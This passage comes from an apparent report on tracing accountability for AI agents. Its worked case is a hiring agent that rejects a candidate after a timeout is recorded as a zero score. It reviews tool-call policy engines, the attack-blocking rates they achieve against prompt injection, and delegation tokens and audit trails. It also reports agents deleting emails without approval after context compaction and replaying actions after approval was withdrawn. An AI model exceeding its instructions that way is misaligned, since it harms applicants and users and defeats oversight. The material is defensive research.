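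If a form asked for a purpose, many employers would probably write something as broad as "support recruitment". That statement has no conditions or expiry, and it permits any data and any effect related to hiring. A good test of a purpose statement is to name an action by this agent that it would rule out. "Support recruitment" would permit the rejection for a missing score, a search of the candidate's social media, and the candidate database that the ICO objected to.

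### Purpose labels in databases

Software that checks purposes is older than agents. Byun and Li (2008), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, arrange an organisation's purposes in a tree, with general purposes at the top and specific ones below. An administrator labels the data, down to single cells if necessary, with the purposes for which people may and may not use it. Each query comes with a stated purpose, and the database returns only the data whose labels permit that purpose:

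permitted purposes = (allowed purposes and everything below them) − (prohibited purposes and everything above or below them)

Suppose the employer collects data on ethnicity and labels it as allowed for "recruitment" but prohibited for "selection", which is one branch of recruitment. An agent that gives its purpose as "equality monitoring", another branch, gets the data. An agent that gives its purpose as "recruitment" is refused, because recruitment includes selection. Agents can therefore lose access by stating their purpose too broadly, which is a good incentive to be specific.

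The system can check whether a user's role entitles them to claim a purpose, but not whether the claim is true. It also cannot control what happens to the data after it leaves the database. The hiring agent was allowed to read test scores for selection, so purpose labels would not have prevented the rejection.

### Policies written for one task

When an agent can use email, files and a calendar, the same action may be right in one task and wrong in the next. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) therefore proposes generating a new policy for every task. For each function of each tool, the policy records whether the agent may call it, what condition the arguments (the values sent with the call) must meet, and the reason in plain English. A language model writes the policy from the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context that the developer has marked as trusted.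 This model never reads incoming emails or the contents of files, so an outsider can't change the policy by sending a message. Ordinary code then checks each proposed call against the policy and, if it refuses the call, sends the agent the reason.

In Tsai and Bagdasarian's worked example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send messages from Alice to work addresses with "urgent" in the subject, and forbids it to delete anything. But the reason given in the entry on sending limits recipients to known users at work, while the condition in the same entry allows any address at the work domain. They rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to catch such differences. A reviewer should treat the condition as the rule that applied and the reason as commentary.

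Tsai and Bagdasarian tried the method on 20 invented office tasks. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without any policy and 12.0 with generated policies, about one-seventh fewer. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion and none under one that forbade all changes. The generated policies also stopped the agent from forwarding emails in tasks that did not call for it, which the fixed policy against deletion did not. The trial was small and used an old model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and they call the results preliminary.

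They also name two limits they consider fundamental. A policy can only be as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants, and the model can't predict actions that depend on data it isn't allowed to read. If a recruiter typed "process the applications for this vacancy", the resulting policy would have to permit rejections. It would cover missing scores only if the model happened to anticipate them, which the employer had already failed to do.

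### Rules on arguments and on earlier steps

*Progent* (2025) expresses an agent's privileges as a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it depending on their arguments, and can specify what happens after a refusal. According to Shah and Kathrotia, a language model drafts and updates the rules, while a solver (a program that can prove whether new rules permit more than the old ones) ensures that any extension of privileges needs approval. This helps reviewers because nobody can quietly widen the agent's privileges during a run.

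The employer might write a rule that allows the status "rejected" only if the call includes a score below 60. The call on 5 March would pass, because the rule checks the score but not where it came from. Adding the source as another argument would not reliably fix this, because the model fills in the arguments and may write "vendor" whatever the true source.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the underlying limitation in Progent, whose rules each constrain a single call. To adapt the rules between steps, the system has to give the results of earlier calls to a language model, which rewrites the rules. Sapien's policies instead describe permitted sequences of calls and can refer to what earlier calls returned. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first fetch the list of transactions, and may then pay only a sender and an amount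 that appear in it. A language model again writes the policy before the agent starts.

For the hiring agent, such a policy could permit a rejection only if the assessment service had returned a score for this candidate and that score was below the pass mark. Two timeouts return no score, so the policy engine would refuse the rejection. But if the harness inserts an unlabeled zero before the engine records the vendor's reply, the engine would treat it as a failing score and permit the rejection. The same zero makes the log unreliable. Tiffany and colleagues assume that tools behave as documented, but a connector that turns a timeout into a number does not.

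Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two benchmarks under the harsh assumption that an attacker already controls the agent completely. On AgentDojo's short tasks, its policies ruled out 93.2–95.2% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, and the agent completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than it did without a policy. On Toolathlon, whose tasks take dozens of steps, the policies ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks. A list of permitted tools for each task ruled out 82.7–86.8% of attacks on AgentDojo and 32.4% on Toolathlon. Tiffany and colleagues describe these lists as in the style of Tsai and Bagdasarian's framework, but the lists lack that framework's conditions on arguments. The comparison therefore shows Sapien's advantage over plain tool lists, and its advantage over the older framework is probably smaller.

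None of this is standard. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks. All three controlled which tools an agent could reach, but by default none checked the arguments of individual calls.

### The Aegis test

Any check before an action adds delay and will sometimes stop legitimate work. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) measured both for a program that intercepts tool calls before they run. Aegis extracts all the text from a call's arguments, scans it for 22 known risk patterns, and checks the call against policies in a fixed format. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person.

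Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated suite. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries that resembled one of the patterns. Across 1,000 calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds, which is unnoticeable next to the time a model call takes.

The delay is the most useful of these results. Nian and colleagues, who include two of Aegis's three developers, cite it as evidence that checks before execution are feasible. The perfect score on attacks is much weaker evidence. Yuan and colleagues chose the attacks themselves from known categories, and they acknowledge that the program may miss new variants. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of all attacks, catching all of them would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%.

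The test also did not involve purposes. The rejection on 5 March was a well-formed request from the right account with nothing suspicious in its text, and Aegis would probably have allowed it unless someone had written a policy about the origin of scores. A recruiter might want rejections to be held, but a held call waits five minutes for an answer. That is long enough for an engineer on duty and far too short for most recruiters.

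### Purposes that are too broad, out of date or never enforced

Laziness is one reason people write broad purposes. Another is that narrow ones block legitimate work, because their author can't see the data in advance. One of Sapien's policies required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed it as "London Luxury". After enough such refusals, an administrator will be tempted to widen the statement until the refusals stop. A purpose can also become broad without anyone deciding it should, because Sapien generates a broad policy from a vague request. Tiffany and colleagues leave it to some other mechanism to catch the user's mistakes.

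A purpose can also change without leaving a trace. Suppose the employer noticed the problem with missing scores in June and added the condition to its settings. A reviewer who opened those settings in October would see the rule and might conclude that the agent had broken it in March, before it existed. Each version of a purpose statement therefore needs a date and an author, and the action record should include its version number alongside the others.

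Other rules are written down, but no software enforces them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a finding that 84–96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no matching control. The original study, *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026), covers 481 public instruction files for one coding agent, Claude Code. Yan checked whether the product documents a built-in control that would enforce the whole rule without extra code. A language model identified 870 security rules in the files and judged that 16.6% had such a control. Two security practitioners then labeled a sample of 180 passages, and under the strictest reading only 4.4% of the security rules had one.

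The range is wide more because of disagreement about what counts as a match than because of sampling error. The strict end is better supported, since only about 35% of the model's claimed matches held up when the practitioners checked them. A rule with no matching control may still be enforced, because Yan left out hooks, which are small programs that a team can attach to the harness, and did not look at checks outside the instruction file. The search also found only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files.

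Yan's examples are more useful to an employer than the percentages. Built-in controls can enforce "do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but they cannot enforce a condition such as publishing a package only when cutting a release, because they would block publishing either every time or never. "Reject only if the vendor returned a score" is also a conditional rule, so an employer who writes it only in the agent's instructions is relying on the model to follow it.

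### Instructions lost in compaction

The model may also lose the instruction partway through a run. Language models can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a long run approaches the limit, many harnesses replace the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how compaction affects side constraints, its term for instructions about how to do a task that apply throughout the task.

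In one experiment, an agent was asked to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, when a scripted message prompted it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had omitted the constraint in 28 of those 30. Repeating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so an agent can violate even an instruction it has just received.

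The 17% that Shah and Kathrotia cite is the average share of constraints that survived in a larger test, in which Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different constraints into long conversations. Two methods that shorten text without writing a summary kept almost none of the constraints, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the conversation and the prompt. In one set of conversations, retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens (word fragments) and fell steadily as the conversations grew towards 100,000.

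Most of these constraints had little to do with the conversations around them, which presumably made them easier to drop. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects. Most methods did better on these, but none kept more than 28.6%. In the main test, constraints on how an agent reaches an action survived least often. "Get the score before you reject anyone" is a constraint of this kind, and an agent that works through hundreds of applications in one run could easily trigger compaction.

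The remedy is to store constraints separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model extract them from the user's messages into a list, which the harness attached to each summary. The list retained 90–95% of the constraints, and the agent then complied in 93–96% of tests. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness build this list before any outside text enters the conversation, check every summary against it, and record the result.

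For rejections, 93–96% is still not good enough. If code reads the purpose statement from the employer's settings and checks it before each action, the check doesn't depend on the model's memory. Compaction may still make the agent propose a forbidden rejection, but the proposal will fail and the record will show the attempt.

### When nobody can list the steps in advance

Stating each action's purpose seems to require that somebody know beforehand what the agent will do, and the appeal of an agent is that nobody has to. The evidence partly supports this objection. Tsai and Bagdasarian concede that their method can't predict the actions needed for a request like "carry out the tasks in my manager's email", and Sapien's failures were mostly wrong guesses about data or workflow.

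The objection is much weaker if the employer states a purpose for each kind of effect the agent can have. The employer can list the ways the agent can change something for an applicant, because they depend on the tools it has given the agent. In the hiring case, these are a score, a status, a calendar entry and a message. Four purpose statements would cover them whatever steps the agent took first, and a looser rule about which data the agent may use could cover reading. The employer can't predict whether the agent will read the CV before the test score or search the calendar twice, but it has little reason to care.

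Several systems work in roughly this way. *ToolGuardian* (2026) applies rules to a tool's capabilities and effects, and to combinations of tools. It also analyses how each tool behaves, because a description may omit side effects. For instance, changing an applicant's status to "rejected" might make the applicant-tracking system send an email automatically. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) has developers write the rules in advance for each function of an application, with variants for different user intentions. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) does start from a plan, which the system makes once per task, but it sends calls outside the plan to a reasoning model for further review.

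Sapien can also leave part of a policy open until the agent has read a source the user named, such as a to-do list, and then generate the missing part from that source. This handles the manager's email, but it also lets anyone who can edit the source decide what the agent may do. Using it with CVs would be a bad idea because the applicants who write them have an interest in the outcome.

Writing purpose statements for classes of effect works less well for a general assistant. Toolathlon gives its agents over 600 tools, and nobody will write careful statements for all of them. Some conditions also can't be tested exactly. A program can check that a rejection email went to the right address, but deciding whether its wording is fair to the candidate takes judgement. Sapien passes such questions to a language model, which could be wrong. An employer can still write the condition down and mark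 it for human review. If no purpose statement covers an effect, the harness should refuse the action and ask a person, even if the model's explanation for it is good.

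## Naming the owner and tracing who authorised an action

If the harness blocks an action and refers it to a person, someone must have chosen that person in advance. The candidate who complains in October also needs a person to deal with, who may well be someone else.

It helps to separate three questions: which agent acted, who authorised it, and who is accountable for what it did. In the hiring case, the screening agent acted and a recruiter had switched it on for this vacancy, but nobody is accountable for it because the employer never named an owner. The recruiter would be a poor substitute, even though her name is in the record, because she only decided to use the agent for one vacancy. She didn't write the default that turned a timeout into a zero, and she had no power to change it.

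### Shared accounts and borrowed identities

Programs usually sign in to other programs through service accounts, which belong to software instead of a person. Suppose the employer has one such account, "hr-automation", for the screening agent, a scheduling agent and a script that imports applications overnight. The applicant-tracking system records that "hr-automation" rejected the candidate. Any of the three programs could have done it, and so could anyone in IT who knows the password. The agent platform's log may identify which one did, but the reviewer can't check that log against any record outside the platform. The employer also can't suspend the screening agent by closing the account without stopping the imports too.

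Letting the agent sign in as the recruiter is worse. The applicant-tracking system would then record, falsely, that she rejected the candidate herself.

*AI Identity* (2026) explains why organisations end up with one of these arrangements. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for delegated access, lets a person authorise one program to use another on their behalf without handing over a password. The program receives an access token, which sets out what its holder may do and for how long. OAuth was designed for cases where the person is there to consent and authority passes only once, from the person's program to one service. An agent works for hours without the person and may call other agents. Without changes to OAuth, the agent's developers either have it reuse the user's token or give it a permanent key with broad powers, and both destroy the accountability that OAuth was meant to provide.

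Singapore has the most detailed official advice on this. The digital ministry's press release, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), announced the first version on 22 January. Version 1.5 came out in May with feedback from over 60 companies and was last updated on 5 June. The framework, the Infocomm Media Development Authority's (IMDA's) *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends that every agent have its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically, and that one central system issue and track these identities. Records should also distinguish an agent acting independently from one acting for a particular user. The entry for 5 March would then show that the screening agent was acting for the recruiter.

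IMDA would let an organisation tie an agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Only a human user is good enough for review, because the reviewer needs a specific person to contact. A department's name doesn't identify one, and if the identity is tied to a supervising agent, the reviewer still has to find out who is responsible for that agent.

An agent can be linked to a person without revealing that person's identity to everyone. Shah and Kathrotia cite a national system in which two public agencies each hold part of the link between an agent and its legal owner, so an investigator needs a separate legal order against each agency to identify the owner.

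IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not work well for agents that serve several users with different permissions, or that create other agents. It refers readers to the OpenID Foundation's paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* for a fuller account.

### How authority passes from the recruiter to the email system

Most proposals extend OAuth instead of replacing it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) builds on OAuth 2.0 and on OpenID Connect, an extension that adds a token with information about the human user. It proposes similar tokens for agents, and a central server where users could set a policy once for all their agents. A recruiter could then use one policy to forbid all their agents from rejecting candidates.

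The mechanism for passing authority on already exists. Under RFC 8693, the standard for OAuth token exchange, a program presents the token it holds to an authorisation server and receives a new one for the next step. The field "sub" in the new token names the person on whose behalf the program acts, and the field "act" names the program now acting. In the hiring case, the exchanges might look like this:

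| Step | "sub" | "act" | What the token allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiter switches the agent on | Recruiter | – | Whatever the recruiter may do for this vacancy |
| The harness exchanges the recruiter's token for one of the agent's own | Recruiter | Screening agent | Read applications, change statuses, cancel interviews and send template emails for this vacancy |
| The email connector exchanges the agent's token | Recruiter | Email connector, with the screening agent nested inside | Send one message from template 7 |

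The email system can now distinguish the recruiter from the software that acts for her. But the token's nested list of earlier actors is weak evidence. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the path across several exchanges. In an earlier version of the draft, they described the earlier actors as "informational only". The standard also doesn't specify whether a program that exchanges a token twice should appear twice, so a reviewer can't tell from the token how many steps there were.

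Prasad and colleagues propose six formats for the chain, which differ in how much of it they disclose. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, addresses a related problem: tokens have no consistent way to mark each actor's type. Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, and the IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, accepts references to such drafts only as work in progress. *AI Identity* finds no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain of agents trace the authority back to the original person.

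Inside one organisation, the authorisation server's log offers a simple way around much of this. The employer's server issues every token, so the log can record who asked for each exchange and what the server granted. A reviewer can then rebuild the chain even if the final token has lost half of it. This stops working once authority passes to a vendor with its own server, unless the vendor shares its log.

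### Authority that narrows at each handoff

In the table, each token allows less than the one before. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposal despite its version number, would make this a rule:

permissions after a handoff ⊆ permissions before it

It also requires systems to validate the entire chain and recommends time limits. But a program can pass on all its permissions and still satisfy the rule, so the email connector could receive the recruiter's full authority. An employer should therefore require each token to allow only what the next step needs.

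IMDA similarly advises that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have, and that authorisations should be non-transferable by default. Token exchange only partly meets the second recommendation. The email connector has to receive the agent's token before exchanging it for a new one, but the server decides whether to issue the new token and what it allows.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how specific an authorisation can be. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each cycle, the human resources director issues a credential that covers only that cycle and lists the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and the maximum size of the bank transfer. This is the company's own account, but an employer could apply the same idea to a hiring agent by authorising it one vacancy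 at a time.

Narrow authority would have limited the damage on 5 March without preventing the rejection, because the recruiter was entitled to reject applicants and had passed that power on. Only a condition on the score's source would have stopped it. Here is the whole chain, again with invented details:

| Who | What they authorised or did | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Head of recruitment, 12 January | Approved the agent for screening applicants | Minutes of the meeting |
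| System administrator, 9 February | Created the agent's identity and gave it access to the applicant-tracking system, calendar and email | Identity system |
| Recruiter, 2 March | Switched the agent on for this vacancy, with a pass mark of 60 | Vacancy settings |
| Authorisation server, 5 March | Issued a token for the agent to act for the recruiter | Server log |
| Screening agent, 5 March | Rejected the candidate, cancelled the interview and requested an email | Action records |
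| Email connector, 5 March | Exchanged the agent's token and sent the email | Server log and mail log |

Every link survives, so the rejection would count as fully attributed. But between them, the three people had only allowed the agent to reject low scorers, and none of them had considered what it should do with someone who had no score. A reviewer would be wrong to conclude that the recruiter authorised the rejection, even though the recruiter's name is in every token.

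### One approval, several executions

If the employer responds by requiring a recruiter to approve each rejection, each approval must count only once. Suppose a recruiter approves a rejection and the applicant-tracking system makes the change, but the confirmation never reaches the agent. The recruiter then notices a mistake and reinstates the candidate, while the agent requests authorisation again. If the server checks only whether the agent has used its earlier token, it will issue a new one, and the agent will reject the candidate a second time on an approval that the recruiter has withdrawn.

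Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, call this semantic replay. They gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions and made the outcomes uncertain in four ways. With three repetitions, this produced 10,152 runs. The agent proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 of them (39.8%). The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a delegation or restart. Single-use tokens blocked every attempt to reuse the old token, but the server issued a new one for every repeated request.

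Every run contained an uncertain outcome by design, so the 39.8% is not an estimate of how often this happens in normal use. Asking again after a lost confirmation is often sensible, and the fault is in a server that treats the repeated request as a new approval.

The remedy is to count executions per approval, not per token. Xu and colleagues identify an approval by the action, the person's confirmation and a budget *b*, the number of times the agent may carry out the action. A durable ledger holds one record for each approval, and a repeated request returns that record instead of creating another. Each permitted execution moves from "issued" to "prepared" before the agent acts and to "committed" afterwards. If the agent has to retry, it sends the same key as before, so that the receiving program can recognise the request and return the earlier result. This gives the bound

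effects ≤ executions started ≤ executions issued ≤ *b*

The leftmost inequality holds only if the receiving program honours the key. Ordinary email generally doesn't, so the candidate might still get two rejection letters.

In tests on the 282 actions, the ledger prevented all duplicates, provided that the receiving program recognised repeated keys. Xu and colleagues also built a version with a different kind of token but the same stored state. It worked equally well, so the protection comes from the stored count. Progent, which uses rules to limit what an agent may call, allowed every reissued approval the researchers tried. The ledger took an average of 0.92 milliseconds per action, so speed is not a reason to avoid it.

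The ledger has to detect when two differently worded calls would have the same effect. With matching rules written for each tool, it missed about 3 of 324 equivalent pairs, compared with 45 without them. It also depends on correct inputs. When Xu and colleagues deliberately mislabelled outside data as the user's own authority, 94.1% of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action. Similarly, if "reject, score 0" were approved by mistake, the ledger would ensure that it executed exactly once but would not catch the error.

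Shah and Kathrotia add that the count should be kept outside the model's prompt, because a retry or rollback can cut or replay the conversation and remove the evidence of an earlier execution.

### A register of owners

A delegation chain ends with whoever granted the authority, and that person may have left or may never have understood the agent. The owner needs a separate entry, which the employer writes before the agent starts. A register entry for the hiring agent could look like this:

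| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Screening agent, with its identity number and the versions of its purpose statements |
| Owner | The head of recruitment, by name, since 12 January 2026 |
| Deputy | A second named person with the same powers |
| Power to suspend | Owner or deputy, acting alone and at any hour; date of the last test |
| Power to change | Pass marks and purpose statements directly; the harness through a request that the product team must answer within five working days |
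| Review date | Every six months, and after any change of model, harness or vendor |
| If the owner leaves | The deputy takes over the same day; the agent stops if no new owner accepts within ten working days |
| Earlier owners | Names and dates |

The owner's power to suspend the agent is the entry most worth testing, because it's easy to write down and may not work. *AI Identity* describes a convenient method: a vault stores the agent's credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them, which the owner cancels to suspend it. But the owner could cancel the reference halfway through a case, after the status has changed and before the email has gone out, so the owner also needs a list of unfinished cases.

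Registers usually go out of date when people leave. The employer should connect the register to the process that closes a leaver's accounts, so that nobody has to remember to update it. The same process should end any authority that the leaver had delegated. If the recruiter resigns, the agent should stop working on her vacancies until a colleague switches it on again. An agent with a shared service account would keep working. The register must also keep the names of former owners, because a reviewer in October needs to know who owned the agent in March.

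IMDA recommends a central catalogue of agents to find anomalies and remove identities that nobody needs. It also recommends refusing an action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable, which is a good rule for an agent that no longer has an owner.

No owner can do all the work alone. IMDA divides responsibility within an organisation among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and set limits on their data. Product teams build, test and monitor them. Security teams set protections and look for weaknesses. Users follow the rules and report problems. Under this division, the default zero was the product team's mistake, while the leaders were responsible for the decision to let an agent reject people without approval. The recruiter would have had a duty to report a problem only once she could see it.

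The framework includes a working example from PwC Singapore, whose system of three agents drafts sections of internal reports. A use-case owner answers for responsible use and proper oversight, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the software, and specialists check each draft. Separating the owner from the builders is sensible, since someone who didn't write the software is more likely to question it. But the owner's listed duties don't include switching the system off. That may be tolerable for report drafts, which specialists check anyway, but not for rejections that go straight to candidates.

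### Employer and vendor

If the employer bought the agent, the person who wrote the default may work for another company. IMDA tells organisations to set out each party's obligations in a contract and to ask vendors for an identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If a vendor can't provide them, the organisation should look for another product or give the agent less to do. MSD, a pharmaceutical company in one of the case studies, confines agents built into vendors' products to those products by default. That makes it much easier to tell whose agent did what, but it would stop a hiring agent from using the calendar and email it needs.

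In the United States, the leading case on this division is *Mobley v. Workday*. According to a September 2026 guide in the National Law Review, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software discriminated against older applicants after he made more than 150 applications through its site. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed his claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the "agent" of employers who had delegated screening to it, but rejected the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency. On 16 May 2025, the court conditionally certified a collective action for age discrimination, the latest ruling the guide covers. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated.

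"Agent" here has its legal meaning of a party that acts for another. The company Workday can be an agent in this sense, but its software can't, at least under the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Restatement treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. An employer therefore can't blame the software as it might blame an employee who ignored instructions.

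A claim against the vendor doesn't release the employer. The National Law Review guide finds no federal statute that excuses an employer from discrimination liability because a vendor made the decision. Contracts often shift costs to the employer too. The law firm Dickinson Wright reports that one major AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms may decide which company pays, but the candidate never agreed to them.

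The theory in *Mobley* depends on who did the screening. A delegation chain is good evidence of that because it would help show whether the employer or the vendor set the pass mark, wrote the default and had the power to change it. The false zero might not be discrimination, since a timeout could affect any applicant. It would become a discrimination problem if timeouts were more common for, say, applicants who took an accessible version of the test on a separate server.

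The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would probably not help this candidate. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced it on 1 October 2026, and on 9 November Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal. It would expose companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability when those agents hack into something. The hiring agent used permissions that the employer had given it, so it did not hack into anything.

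### Blame without control

Naming an owner risks blaming that person for a failure they had little control over. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed in this way when an automated system fails. The person protects the system's reputation by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

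The recruiter could easily end up in this position. Her name is in every token, she was the last person to change the settings, and she is junior enough to discipline. An approval button would add to the problem if her screen had shown only "Score: 0". Better tracing alone doesn't solve this, and may make it worse by producing a neat record that leads to the wrong person.

Elish's concept identifies a risk, but an employer can't use it to determine how common the risk is or whether a given owner faces it. To judge whether an owner faces it, the employer needs to check whether that person could, at the time, have found out about the failure, stopped the agent and had the cause fixed. On 5 March, the recruiter might have been able to pause the agent, but she couldn't see the timeouts or change the default. The head of recruitment could have demanded both an alert and a repair, so ownership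 belongs with that role. The register should also include refused requests, so that a reviewer would know if, for example, the owner had asked for an alert in February and a director had turned it down to save money.

### An impossibility theorem about shared responsibility

Shah and Kathrotia cite a more radical objection, which is that in some teams of people and agents no division of responsibility can be right. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove this within a causal model under four conditions:

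- **Attributability:** only those who helped to cause an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant has more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only if people and agents form a feedback loop, in which each responds to the others. It measures an agent's autonomy as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: how far it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how far it forms beliefs independently of that supervisor. Let Λ be the lowest such product among the AI agents in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that for some outcomes only the loop's members have any causal effect, and that each member can foresee those outcomes with a probability of at most 1 − Λ. In a loop of *n* members, the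 shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

With three members and Λ = 0.7, the shares add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. More auditing doesn't help unless it also reduces the agents' autonomy.

The theorem does not cover the rejection on 5 March, because no person took part in the run, so there was no loop between people and agents. It also does not cover one-way review, however autonomous the agent. A loop would arise if the agent revised its ranking after each of the recruiter's corrections while she adjusted her decisions to the new ranking. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, uses recruiters' corrections to refine its agents over time. This is a loop in the ordinary sense, but Tibebu and Shemtaga advise only against agents that adapt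 to reviewers within the same round of decisions.

The proof's conclusion is less troubling than it sounds, because its foreseeability condition is hard to accept. A drunk driver may have had a 1% chance of hitting someone on the way home, but nobody would cap the driver's share of the blame at 1%. The model also divides responsibility among people and software alike, so even below the threshold, a "legitimate" division could assign most of it to an AI agent, which can't compensate a candidate. And the threshold rises with the number of participants in the loop, from 0.5 for two to 0.9 for ten. This implies that adding participants makes responsibility easier to allocate, but experience with large organisations suggests that it gets harder.

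There is also no evidence yet about real teams, and nobody has measured Λ for a deployed hiring agent. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions, but they describe this as a test of internal consistency.

They offer several ways to address this gap. An employer can reduce the agent's autonomy, for instance by requiring approval, or remove the feedback loop. It can also hold a group jointly responsible, as courts do when they make each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. Their model also allows responsibility to be assigned to one human overseer who neither caused nor could foresee the outcome, but this fills the gap formally by creating the crumple zone that Elish describes.

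Naming an owner avoids this if the employer separates the duty to answer from fault. Shah and Kathrotia similarly distinguish tracing a technical failure from allocating legal or organisational responsibility. The head of recruitment can owe the candidate an explanation, a corrected status and a new interview even if they did not cause the zero. Any discipline or damages should depend on who controlled the default and who knew about it.

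## Joining records from separate software systems

To find out who controlled the default, a reviewer has to trace the zero from the rejection back to the harness. The evidence is in five systems, and each records the same minute differently. The applicant-tracking system has a status, the calendar has an event, and the mail server has a message, but none of these entries refers to the others.

### Decision provenance

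Data provenance is a record of where data came from, where it went and what happened to it on the way. Scientists use it to make their results reproducible. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, apply it to accountability. They want records that expose the whole "decision pipeline", meaning the inputs to a decision, the decision itself, and its effects on other systems. Two of them later helped write the reviewability framework.

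They argue that people usually lose sight of data when it crosses a boundary between two programs or two organisations. In their example, a faulty sensor sets off a series of failures elsewhere, and nobody connects the failures to the sensor because they are too far from it in time and space. The hiring case has the same form, starting with a vendor's slow answer and ending with a rejection email.

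A reviewer can trace the pipeline back from the rejection to the source of the zero, and forward to everything the zero affected, which the employer needs to know before it can correct the error. This requires a record of more than the data. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021), a later restatement, also includes system configurations in the record, and the default for missing scores is one such configuration.

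Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways to capture provenance. Disclosed provenance comes from code that a developer wrote to record particular details, so it contains only what the developer thought to record. Observed provenance comes from the underlying platform, which records whatever passes through it. This method misses less but produces far more material, most of it irrelevant. The harness's action records are disclosed provenance, while a network gateway that logs every call leaving the agent would supply observed provenance. Singh and colleagues expect most systems to need both. An employer with both can also check one against the other.

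They did not build such a system, and they leave open how to reconcile records that several organisations hold separately.

### How an identifier travels with a call

The usual method is a correlation identifier, and it takes four steps:

1. The harness creates a random identifier at the start of a run.
2. It sends the identifier with every call.
3. Each program that receives a call stores the identifier with its own entry, and passes it on with any calls it makes in turn.
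4. A reviewer later searches every system for the identifier.

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the body that maintains the web's technical specifications, covers the second step and part of the third. It defines a header called `traceparent`, a line of text that accompanies a web request:

`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

| Field | Size | Value in the sample | Meaning |
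|---|---|---|---|
| version | 1 byte | 00 | Version of the format |
| trace-id | 16 bytes | 4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736 | The whole trace |
| parent-id | 8 bytes | 00f067aa0ba902b7 | This particular request, as the caller knows it |
| trace-flags | 1 byte | 01 | The caller may have recorded this request |

A program that follows the standard must pass the header on in its outgoing requests. If it records its own step, it keeps the trace-id and replaces the parent-id with an identifier for that step. A reviewer can therefore collect the entries by trace-id and use the parent-ids to work out which request led to which. A second header, `tracestate`, lets each tracing product add its own data. W3C's candidate second version of the standard adds a flag for randomly generated trace-ids.

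Neither header may contain personal information. An application number identifies a person to anyone who can open the applicant-tracking system, so it should go in the request body instead.

Many agents send their tool calls in a common format, the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP. The current version of the specification, released on 28 July 2026, puts `traceparent` and `tracestate` in a field called `_meta`, which accompanies each request. OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP use the same field. These fixed names let a trace follow a tool call from the agent's application to the tool's server and on to whatever that server calls. The trace would break if one developer added a prefix that another developer's software didn't recognise.

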